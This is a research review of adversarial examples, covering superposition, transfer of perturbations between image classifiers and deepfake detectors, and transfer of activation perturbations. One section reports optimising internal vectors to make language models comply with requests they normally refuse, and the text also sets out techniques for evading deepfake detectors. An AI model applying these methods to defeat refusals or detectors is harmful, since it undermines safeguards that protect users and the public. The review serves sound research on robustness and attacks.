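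The two overlapping arrangements come from an example in Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. For a linear network, they derive the most damaging perturbation of a given L2 length. If the columns of $W_e$ are the feature directions, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions that the network uses to score the current class and the wrong one, then

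$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

For the second row, this means raising cat by 1 part, lowering dog by 1 part and raising grass by 1.41 parts. A change of length 0.06 in this direction brings the cat reading to 0.56 and the dog reading to 0.54, so the network answers cat. That answer is wrong, because the image still contains more dog (0.57) than cat (0.53). If grass had its own dimension, the answer would change only if the image contained more cat than dog.

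Real layers may represent thousands of features, and small overlaps can add up just as tiny pixel changes do in the linear argument. If 1,000 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising each by 0.01 raises the cat reading by 1.

### Changing how much features overlap

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then rebuild all 100. They controlled superposition by varying how often each feature was present, from 10% to 100% of the time across 30 networks. When features are rare, they seldom interfere, so the network does better by packing more of them into the same units.

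The attack changed each input by 10% of the average input length. These networks don't output labels, so damage here means the error in the rebuilt features. Damage generally rose with the number of features per dimension, except for one dip where the networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

Making features rarer also changes the data, which could affect robustness in other ways. Gorton and Lewis therefore tested the opposite direction, using adversarial training to make networks more robust at the same levels of rarity and then examining their superposition. The adversarially trained networks were more robust and had fewer features per dimension. In the pair they compared in detail, the adversarially trained network had about half the average interference of the ordinary one. Many of the adversarially trained networks were more robust than expected from their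 amount of superposition, so how the overlaps are arranged probably matters too.

Stevinson and colleagues used a task in which each input holds evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network must pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. The researchers could recompute the correct answer after every perturbation and exclude perturbations that changed it. This table gives the robust accuracy with a perturbation budget of 0.2.

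| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

When there were as many dimensions as classes, the researchers found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts at any budget they tried. Accuracy in this setting was still below 100%, probably because some inputs were misclassified from the start or had a different correct answer after the change. When the researchers forced one class's direction to be at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not affect that class's inputs.

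This is causal evidence, because only the compression of the classes changed, and the adversarial examples appeared with that change. But the task makes the result fairly easy to get. An uncompressed linear network can learn the exact rule that defines the right answer. No one can write down such a rule for photographs, so extra dimensions may not help an image classifier as much.

The perturbations found by projected gradient descent had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the formula's prediction, compared with about 0 for random directions. This match confirms the formula, but it is weak evidence for superposition. For a linear network, $W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$ is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, so an attack that follows gradients should match it whether or not features overlap. The experiments that change the amount of compression are a better test of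 superposition.

### Why shared overlaps make attacks transfer

If one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of another's, both networks have the same dot products between features, so the formula gives the same most damaging input perturbation for both, even though their hidden activations have different coordinates. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which classes tend to have evidence in the same input. They trained networks from different random starting weights, computed attacks on one and tried them on another.

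| How evidence for different classes occurs | Similarity of the arrangements | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.18 | 5% |
| In pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Mostly with neighbours in a ring of classes | 0.92 | 98% |

The similarity is the correlation between two networks' lists of overlaps, measured for six classes in two dimensions. The transfer rates are for seven classes in two dimensions. When classes occur independently, many arrangements work equally well, and each network learns its own arrangement. With the ring, few arrangements work well, because classes that often occur together have to interfere as little as possible.

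The researchers controlled the data, so its effect on transfer is causal in this setting. The claim that this effect works through the arrangement of features is an inference, but it is well supported because the mathematics predicts it and the similarity rises with the transfer rate.

### What happens in image classifiers

Nobody can yet control the amount of superposition throughout a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet18s that had undergone adversarial training with different budgets, and trained sparse autoencoders on their activations. The more robust the network, the more accurately the autoencoder reconstructed its activations from a given number of features. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. I think another is possible, because activations that vary along fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct,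 however much the features overlap.

Gorton and Lewis also counted active autoencoder features in the network's last stage. Projected gradient descent raised the average count from 126 to 351, which is expected if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. The single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues raised it only to 128. They compared these counts with those for ordinary images but not with those for images with random noise of the same size, which might also activate extra features.

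Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer and trained the whole network on CIFAR-10. For each successful attack, they used the overlaps between class directions to predict how the scores of the classes not involved in the error would change, then compared these predictions with the actual changes. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, and fell to 0.81 with three, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

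The width of the layer was an intervention, but what it changed was the pattern of the attack. Robust accuracy barely moved:

| Dimensions before the class scores | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The paper uses these figures to argue that the weakness isn't just a result of lower capacity. They also suggest that superposition in the last layer isn't the main cause. With two dimensions, about 20% of the images that the network had classified correctly were still classified correctly after the attack. With ten, one for each class, only about 15% were, although the class directions overlapped much less. Overlaps in earlier layers might still be responsible, since this experiment didn't alter them.

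### Whether the explanations compete

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary. Their toy networks support the claim that it is sufficient. Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images suggests that it isn't necessary, because the task needs only one feature, although memorising wrong labels might itself cause some superposition. Gorton and Lewis have a bolder title, but they also limit their claim, saying that their evidence can't show how much of the weakness in real networks comes from superposition.

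The explanations based on non-robust features and superposition are mostly compatible. The first concerns which patterns in the data predict the label, and the second concerns how a network represents those patterns. A faint whisker pattern might be a real clue to "cat" and also overlap with the network's direction for "dog". The relabelling experiment can't be used to decide between the two explanations, because Gorton and Lewis also account for it with superposition. They propose that perturbations teach a new network because they contain interfering combinations of useful features.

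Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's robustness to the data and the perturbation budget, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which features it overlaps with. To test which view is right, one would have to train image classifiers on the same data to the same accuracy, change the overlaps in every layer, and measure how large a perturbation each classifier withstands. Changing the overlaps in only the last layer made little difference, so for now I lean towards non-robust features as the explanation for ordinary image classifiers, at least for the errors that transfer.

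The superposition account could also be tested by measuring how well attacks transfer. In vision transformers trained only on CIFAR-10, the class directions overlapped in similar ways whatever the random starting weights. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer trained on millions of other images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100% and the order of the classes differed at random between runs. If attacks transfer because networks share overlaps in the last layer, they should transfer less well between these more accurate networks.

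## Tests of whether perturbed inputs fool other models

To test transfer, experimenters compute a perturbation on a source model, add it to an input, and count how often a target model misclassifies the result. Fawzi and colleagues proved that some small perturbations must fool both of two similar classifiers. An attack on one model may not find these perturbations, so experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

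### What a transfer rate counts

Two papers could report different transfer rates for the same experiment if they count different images. Suppose an experimenter perturbs 1,000 images and 900 of them fool the source model. The target model misclassifies 270 of those 900, including 60 that it had already misclassified before they were perturbed. The transfer rate is 27% of all the images, or 30% of those that fooled the source model. Excluding the 60 earlier errors lowers the second figure to 23% (210 of 900), or to 25% (210 of 840) if those images are also removed from the denominator.

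Transfer can appear to occur where there is almost none if a model already misclassifies many unaltered inputs. In tests on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues computed perturbations on a linear classifier with a weak penalty on large weights. A second linear classifier, with a very strong penalty, misclassified 22.7% of the altered digits, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered ones, so the perturbations had hardly any effect on it.

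### How the size of the change affects transfer

Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether errors transfer between networks that have no training images in common. They split 60,000 digits into halves and trained three small networks. Networks A and B were trained on the first half but had layers of different widths. Network C had the same design as A but was trained on the second half. The table shows each network's error rate on separate test images. Perturbation sizes are root mean square changes per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

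| Change to the test images | A's errors | B's errors | C's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Attack on A, about 0.06 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Attack on B, about 0.06 | 6.3% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Attack on C, about 0.06 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Attack on A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Attack on B, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
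| Attack on C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The attacks at 0.06 used the smallest change the search could find, which moves an image just past the source network's decision boundary. If the target's boundary is slightly further away in the same direction, the attack fails, but a modestly larger one succeeds. Enlarging the attacks on A from 0.06 to 0.1 raised C's error rate from 5.9% to 43%, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect. A transfer test that uses only minimal perturbations will therefore understate how much two models have in common.

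Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the tests to other kinds of model and to ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models. They report that adversarial examples largely transfer well, both within and between kinds of model. According to Liu and colleagues, the kinds included decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by comparing it with stored training examples. Such models share no layers or weights with a neural network, so a common design can't explain these errors, and the training data is a more likely cause.

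Papernot and colleagues also showed that an attacker can obtain a source model by sending inputs to the target, recording the labels it returns, and training a substitute on the labeled inputs. The substitute does not have to be a deep network.

### Any wrong label or a chosen one

Because digits are easy to classify, Liu and colleagues moved the test to photographs in 1,000 classes. They altered images to fool each of five networks, then tested those images on the other four. With perturbations of about 23 on a scale from 0 to 255, the target networks misclassified 61% to 95% of the images from untargeted attacks. Gaussian noise caused far fewer errors. Each figure comes from only 100 photographs, so small differences between networks could be due to chance.

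Perturbations below 2 were enough to fool the source network, but they transferred poorly. Reliable transfer needed much larger perturbations, and at 23 the change may well be visible.

Attacks that aimed at a particular wrong label produced that label every time on the source network but only 0% to 4% of the time on another network, and larger perturbations did not help. To see why, Liu and colleagues mapped the labels that five networks gave to images on a flat slice through the space of images around one photograph. The region with the correct label had a similar outline in all five networks, so a change that moved the image out of that region in one network tended to do so in the others. Further out, the networks disagreed about the label, and no network used more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere on the slice.

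Attacking several networks at once worked much better. If $J_i(x')$ is network $i$'s list of class probabilities for the altered image $x'$, and $t$ is the chosen wrong label, the attack minimises

$$-\log \Big( \sum_i \alpha_i \, J_i(x')_t \Big)$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. Liu and colleagues used four networks with equal weights and kept the fifth as the target. The fifth gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of the images, depending on the network. These perturbations were larger, at about 30, but size alone is an unlikely explanation because it had not helped with a single source. For untargeted attacks, the perturbations were smaller than before, at about 17, and the fifth network still classified at most 6% of the images correctly.

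### How many directions two models share

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that perturbations transfer because different models learn similar weights. If so, two models should share many of the directions in which a small step causes an error. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues counted these directions on handwritten digits in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017).

Their method relies on a fact about right angles. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss, and suppose that a step of the allowed length causes an error if it raises the loss by at least a fraction $\alpha$ of what a step straight along $g$ would achieve. The number of such steps that can all be at right angles to each other, in $d$ dimensions, is then at most

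$$k = \min\left\{ \left\lfloor \tfrac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor,\ d \right\}$$

and a set of that size always exists. The limit follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The squared components of $g$ along perpendicular directions can't add up to more than $\|g\|^2$, and each contributes at least $\alpha^2\|g\|^2$. If the budget is five times the distance to the boundary along the gradient, $\alpha$ is 1/5 and there are 25 directions.

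Using perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 5, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 directions that fooled a fully connected source network. About 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper one. For two convolutional networks, the usual design for images, the counts were only 15 and 2. But random mixtures of the directions found on the source still fooled the convolutional target 63% of the time, compared with 89% for the fully connected target.

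The figure of 25 dimensions applies to two simple networks and depends on the allowed perturbation length. By the formula, doubling that length would quadruple the number of directions on the source model, as long as the loss stays roughly linear. The length used, 5, was also large. Spread over the 784 pixels of a digit, it is about 0.18 per pixel, three times the change that Szegedy and colleagues needed.

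Tramèr and colleagues then measured the distance between two models' decision boundaries. For most pairs of models, this distance was smaller than the distance from an image to either boundary. This was true in the direction of an adversarial example, in the direction of a digit of another class, and in random directions. A perturbation that fools the source model usually only has to be slightly longer to fool the target model too. Between two deep networks, the average distance between boundaries in the adversarial direction was 0.32. It rose to 0.63 when the target model had undergone an early form of adversarial training, but was still too small to prevent transfer.

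A long perturbation can fool a target model even if it is only slightly aligned with the target's gradient, so this account can still hold for Liu and colleagues' photographs, where the gradients of the five networks were almost at right angles to each other. Suppose the shortest step across the target's boundary has a size of 1.7, roughly what AlexNet needed, and the attack uses a perturbation of size 23. If the boundary is flat, a cosine of about 0.07 between the two networks' gradients is enough to cross it. Although small, this is about 27 times the typical cosine between two random directions in an image of 150,528 numbers.

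### Breaking the similarity between two models

Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, looked at networks' hidden activations to explain why their decision boundaries are similar. They trained pairs of small convolutional networks on handwritten digits and added a penalty that forced the two sets of weights apart. The penalty had no effect on transfer, however far apart the weights were. Although the weights differed, a linear regression on one network's late hidden activations predicted the other's almost perfectly, for both ordinary and adversarial images.

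On its own, this correlation is weak evidence. Two networks that both sort digits well must both represent which digit they have received, so their late activations would probably be related even if their errors were not. Wiedeman and Wang therefore also tried to remove the relation. If $R^2$ is the share of one network's activations that the regression explains, their extra penalty is approximately

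$$-\log(1 - R^2)$$

which is 0 when the regression explains nothing, 0.7 when it explains half and 2.3 when it explains 90%. Networks trained with this penalty fooled each other much less often, for changes of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 per pixel, though many of the attacks still transferred. Average accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 97% to about 95%.

They obtained a similar result within a single model, an autoencoder that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The network splits into two branches at its narrowest point, and the branches join again afterwards. Without the penalty, an attack on one branch nearly always spoiled the image from the other branch too, but with the penalty, one of the two images often survived.

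These are interventions, like the toy experiments in which Stevinson and colleagues raised transfer from 5% to 98% by changing the training data. They support the claim that models share errors because they compute similar features. But the penalty may have made each network discard some information the other used, and Wiedeman and Wang say they can't tell whether this or the loss of linear correlation reduced the transfer. They trained each pair of networks together, so the result doesn't show how similar independently trained networks are.

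### Why robust models make better sources

If transfer depends on shared features, an attacker should prefer a source model that relies on features many other models use. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found that slight adversarial training produces such a source. They took 1,000 photographs, chose a wrong label for each at random, and used an attack budget of 16/255 against versions of ResNet50 that had been trained against perturbations of different L2 lengths. The table shows how often four target models gave the chosen label. Xception and DenseNet121 are convolutional networks, ViT is a transformer, and CLIP is a transformer that learned to match images with captions.

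| Training of the source | Xception | DenseNet121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.9% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Against changes of length 0.1 | 77.2% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| Against changes of length 1 | 56.1% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Attacks built on the ordinary source model already succeeded much more often against convolutional targets than those Liu and colleagues built on single models, probably because the attack method was stronger. It ran for 300 steps and used random image transformations, smoothed gradients and momentum to avoid fitting the source too closely. Attacks from the ordinary source almost always failed against the transformers, and making the source slightly robust helped most there.

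Springer and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network uses many faint patterns that only some other networks use, while a slightly robust one uses patterns that overlap with those of every network they tested. A source network that is too robust does not use faint patterns that ordinary targets still depend on, which would explain why the rates for Xception and DenseNet121 fall again in the last row.

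*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same designs. It used four small models as sources and eight large ones as targets, with convolutional networks and transformers in both groups. The attacks were untargeted, with a budget of 16/255, on 2,000 photographs. The paper reports the target's accuracy, so a lower figure means more transfer. The last column gives the drop in accuracy as a share of the accuracy on unaltered images.

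| Source | Target | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, perturbed | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

Awad and colleagues emphasise the 13.2%, which they interpret as a sign that attacks made with robust models work especially well against other robust models. The figure partly reflects how they measured the effect. Adversarially trained targets were less accurate to begin with, and attacks from adversarially trained sources lowered accuracy by about 51 percentage points in both groups of targets. It is safer to conclude that adversarially trained targets resisted attacks from ordinary sources but not those from adversarially trained sources.

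Adversarially trained sources also have a smaller and less consistent advantage over ordinary sources when the target is ordinary. For three pairs of closely related models, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201, the ordinary source did more damage than its adversarially trained version. An attacker who knows the target's design may therefore do better with an ordinary source of that design.

To explain the pattern, Awad and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected a network's answer. In a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet121 depended on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one depended on feather texture and patches of background. This fits an experiment by Menn and colleagues, who averaged perturbations from many networks and found the outlines of objects in the average.

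Awad and colleagues warn that wider use of adversarial training could make all models easier to attack. This seems overstated, because an attacker with enough computing power can train a robust source model whether or not anyone else does. Publishing such models does save the attacker that work. The robust models in the study were trained only against changes of 2/255, an eighth of the size allowed in the attacks, so the results may not apply to models with stronger protection.

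### Changing generative factors instead of pixels

In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) used the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to turn each photograph into a latent vector. They changed the vector to fool a source network, then decoded it back into an image. The resulting changes are mostly smooth and spread over large areas, unlike the fine-grained changes that most pixel attacks make.

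With ResNet-50 as the source, the new attack fooled the transformer ViT-B/16 on 71.3% of images, compared with 49.5% for the best of seven earlier attacks. The gain was similar for one of the other three transformers and much smaller for the remaining two. On each of the four convolutional targets, at least one earlier attack did slightly better. With VGG-16 as the source, the new attack fooled ViT-B/16 on 93.7% of images, and no earlier attack exceeded 38.8%.

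Two details of the comparison favour the new attack or make the result harder to interpret. The attack can exceed its perturbation budget of 16/255, because the search penalises larger changes but doesn't rule them out. The reported averages also include the source network, which every attack fools almost every time. Excluding it lowers Shaar and colleagues' average for ResNet-50 only from 89.9% to 88.7%, but two of the earlier attacks swap places in the ranking.

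### Weak transfer from one source, strong transfer from many

Average transfer rates can be low for reasons largely unrelated to the target model. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors to label face images as authentic or manipulated, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet photographs or on face recognition) and five sets of manipulated images. They attacked every detector on 2,000 manipulated images with two methods, producing 240,000 altered images, and tested each of these on the other 59 detectors. The perturbation budget was 8/255. An attack succeeded if the target had recognised the original image as manipulated but labelled the altered version authentic.

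The two methods were AutoAttack and CW-EOT. CW-EOT applies small random rotations, shifts and noise during its search, and is designed to push the source detector's score past the threshold by a margin. Both methods fooled the source detector more than 99% of the time, but on the targets, AutoAttack succeeded 7.2% of the time on average and CW-EOT 19.5%.

Mamede and colleagues then compared pairs of detectors that differed in only one respect. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the success rate.

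| What source and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| The same network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| The same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| The same kind of manipulated training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| The same broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Shared design mattered most for one attack and shared pretraining for the other, so no single property of two models determines how well errors transfer between them. Shared pretraining matters in practice because many developers start from the same few public models. Further training on a specific task evidently doesn't remove the weaknesses a model inherits from pretraining.

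The researchers also measured the share of images that evaded each target with at least one attack. This share averaged 96.4% with all 59 other detectors as sources. It was still 64.5% when they excluded sources with the target's design and sources whose training data included all of the target's manipulated images.

This count allows the attacker 60 to 80 attempts per image, so the total can be high even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. Sixty independent attempts with a 2% chance each would succeed at least once for about 70% of images. Mamede and colleagues therefore describe the result as an upper bound. It is relevant to an attacker who can submit many versions of an image and see which ones pass. An attacker with a single blind attempt would have a chance of success closer to the averages of 7.2% and 19.5%.

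The sources behind the 64.5% also weren't entirely unrelated, since those with the same pretraining remained in the pool. And many of the targets were poor detectors. On a mixture of all manipulation types, detectors had on average a 75% chance of rating a manipulated image as more suspicious than an authentic one, where guessing gives 50%. Images that a weak detector only just recognises as manipulated may be easy to push back across its threshold.

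### Whether the same images affect people

If perturbations transfer because they alter real features of the objects, they might also influence people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed et al., 2018) tested this with perturbations made to fool an ensemble of image classifiers. People saw the altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second and had to choose between two classes. The perturbations shifted their choices towards the attack's target class. Turning the perturbations upside down weakened the effect, so the shift did not come only from a loss of image quality.

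In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two altered copies of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the copy that the attack had pushed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

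The viewers showed only a bias in a forced choice, which is a much weaker effect than mistaking a vase for a cat, as a classifier may do with high confidence. Still, these experiments suggest that human vision also uses some of the information that misleads networks, though far less heavily.

### Where transfer fails

Two models can both be vulnerable to small changes without making the same errors. Tramèr and colleagues made a version of a handwritten-digit dataset on which a linear and a quadratic model are both accurate and both vulnerable to direct attack, yet adversarial examples do not transfer between them. As a simpler example, suppose every image has a faint mark in the left corner and another in the right, and each mark reveals the label. If one model uses only the left mark and another uses only the right, both are accurate and a tiny change can fool either, but erasing the left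 mark does not affect the model that uses the right one.

They also worked out conditions on the data under which perturbed inputs must transfer between some simple kinds of model. Under those conditions, an attacker doesn't need a source model. Moving an input in the direction from its own class's average to another class's average is enough to fool a linear model, and can also fool a quadratic one.

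Photographs seem closer to this second situation, at least for networks that learn from similar labelled data. Untargeted errors transfer between most such networks once the perturbation is several times larger than the smallest one that fools the source model. Transfer becomes unreliable when the perturbation is minimal, when the attacker needs one particular wrong label, or when the two models had different pretraining or, as Li and colleagues found, different training goals. An attacker can often overcome these obstacles by using a slightly robust source model or several source models at once. A target that resists attacks from one ordinary source may still be fooled by attacks from another, because the first source may have been a poor match.

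## Tests of whether changes to hidden activations carry over to other models

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that two models can behave identically even when their internal coordinates differ. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains why input perturbations often transfer between models but activation perturbations usually don't.

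### One function in two sets of coordinates

Their argument starts with a network that computes a hidden activation $\phi(x)$ of $H$ numbers and scores it with weights $w$, so that $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network holds the same activation in different coordinates, related to the first by an invertible matrix $Q$, and compensates for this in its weights:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x) \qquad\qquad \tilde w = Q^\top w$$

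The two changes cancel, so both networks give every input, perturbed or not, the same score. An input perturbation computed on one network therefore has the same effect on the other. But if an experimenter adds the same vector $\delta$ to both networks' hidden activations, the first network's score changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$, which are generally different.

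Suppose the first network's activation is $(0.4,\ 0.7)$ and its weights are $(2,\ -1)$. The score is 0.1, so the network predicts "positive". The second network stores the two numbers in the opposite order, $(0.7,\ 0.4)$, with weights $(-1,\ 2)$, and also gets 0.1. Adding $(-0.1,\ 0.1)$ to the first activation lowers the score to $-0.2$ and changes the prediction to "negative". Adding it to the second raises the score to 0.4, further from an error. Swapping the two numbers in the perturbation lowers the second score to $-0.2$ as well.

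For any $Q$, adding $Q^{-1}\delta$ to the second network's activation changes its score by exactly $w \cdot \delta$. Both networks have the same weakness, and the attack fails on the second only because $\delta$ has not been multiplied by $Q^{-1}$.

Gupta and colleagues also calculate how much of the effect survives without translation if $Q$ is a random rotation. Within an L2 budget, the most damaging perturbation of the first network points along $w$. The share of its effect that remains in the second network is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $Qw$, which they call $R$. A random rotation is equally likely to send $w$ in any direction, so $R$ averages zero, and its average size is

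$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 512 dimensions, about 3.5% of the effect survives on average, and it is equally likely to move the score towards an error or away from one. With 4,096 dimensions, 1.2% survives. In a language model, an effect this small would probably leave the activation inside its plateau.

The paper says that the harm falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, but this applies only to the chance of strong transfer, for which it proves

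$$P(|R| \geq t) \leq 2\, e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}$$

With 512 dimensions, the chance that at least a quarter of the effect survives is below one in four million. As the number of dimensions $H$ grows, the average effect shrinks much more slowly than this chance, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{H}$.

A random rotation is a reasonable model of how coordinates can differ between language models. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, show that the normalisation step in these models limits the possible changes of coordinates. The next layer can compensate for a rotation, a reflection or a uniform change of scale, but not for a stretch along one axis. Separately trained models also differ in what they compute, which the derivation does not account for.

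### Ten image classifiers that differ only in their random seed

To test the idea on real networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 classifiers, differing only in random seed, to about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They then searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign 20 images from one class to a chosen wrong class. They applied the perturbation to the pixels or to the hidden activation at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9, and computed it on one, three, five or seven networks at once. They then added it at the same place in networks not used in the search.

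Pixel perturbations worked almost as well on new networks as on the source networks. Activation perturbations worked on the source networks but rarely on new ones. Those at layer 1 occasionally transferred, perhaps because activations so close to the input differ little between networks. Increasing the budget strengthened the attack on the source networks but did not improve transfer.

Using more source networks did not help either, which fits the derivation. Each network's coordinates are random and independent of the others', so a vector that works on seven networks is no better aligned with an eighth.

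Gupta and colleagues' experiment tests transfer, but with changes that are not tiny. Its L-infinity budgets were 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, while Nakkiran used 8/255, or about 0.03, on the same dataset. Gupta and colleagues do not say how they scaled the pixels. On a scale from 0 to 1, their smallest budget is eight times Nakkiran's, and their largest would allow any image to be replaced with any other. If they rescaled the images to a standard deviation of 1, as is common, one unit is about a quarter of the pixel range, and their smallest budget is still about twice Nakkiran's.

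Budgets this large may exaggerate the difference between attacks on pixels and attacks on activations. A large enough change to the pixels can create a recognisable object of the wrong class, which every good classifier should then predict. For activations, a budget of 0.25 could be large or small, depending on their typical size at that layer.

### Language models and models that accept images

Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried to make language models comply with requests the models normally refuse. Earlier researchers had shown that altered text can transfer between such models, but Gupta and colleagues optimised internal vectors against one model and inserted them into others with activations of the same width. Across eight models from different developers, the vectors hardly ever worked on a model other than the source. Their success on the source varied a lot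 between runs, so the test gives only limited evidence about transfer.

The exception was a family of 13 models descended from one Llama model, which the researchers trained further on three different datasets, saving copies along the way. Internal vectors computed on one member consistently worked on the others, often as well as on the source. For the same text, the activations of any two members had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Further training had evidently left the coordinates almost unchanged.

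For vision-language models, the results depended on where the perturbation entered. Altered text could transfer between models, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the target, but two earlier studies had found that altered images did not transfer. In the models that Gupta and colleagues tested, a projector converts image vectors into the format of the language model's token vectors. Because each model learns its own projector, the researchers argue that an image acts more like an activation perturbation than like an ordinary input. Perturbations they computed just after the projector, using only the language model, did transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* makes the same argument and calls geometric alignment the deciding mechanism.

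But mismatched coordinates can't fully explain why the altered images fail to transfer. All these models receive the same pixels, and by the derivation above, two models that compute the same function in different coordinates would respond identically to an altered picture. If an attack works on one model but fails on another, they must compute different functions near that picture. The projectors may have learned different responses to unusual patterns. Gupta and colleagues also list studies in which altered images did transfer between vision-language models. Those studies made meaningful changes to the picture, aimed at a less general effect, or targeted a single request.

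### How alike the activations of different models are

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. If so, activation perturbations might transfer more easily between future models.

Agreement between two models was measured by finding each input's nearest neighbours in each model's activations and counting how many the two models shared. Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of tasks agreed more with each other. When the inputs were pictures and their captions, language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models.

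The highest score between a vision model and a language model was 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong agreement. With ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, a score of 0.16 means that the two models share 1.6 of the ten neighbours on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance.

Critics have since questioned how these comparisons work. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some similarity scores rise with a model's size even when there is nothing in common to find. One such score is centred kernel alignment (CKA). It compares two tables, $K$ and $L$, which list how similar every pair of inputs is in each model:

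$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{Tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\text{Tr}(KK)\,\text{Tr}(LL)}}$$

Wider activations raise this score by chance, and so do deeper models, because the best match is chosen from more pairs of layers. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only similarity above the level found in the shuffled data. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are becoming more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in the distances between those inputs.

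This correction also matters for the CKA scores of up to 0.99 that Gupta and colleagues report between independently developed language models. They computed these scores from 100 texts, using activations with thousands of dimensions. Two unrelated sets of random vectors with 2,048 dimensions would score about 0.95 on 100 inputs, so the reported scores are weak evidence that the models are alike. The cosine similarities that distinguish the 13 related models don't have this problem.

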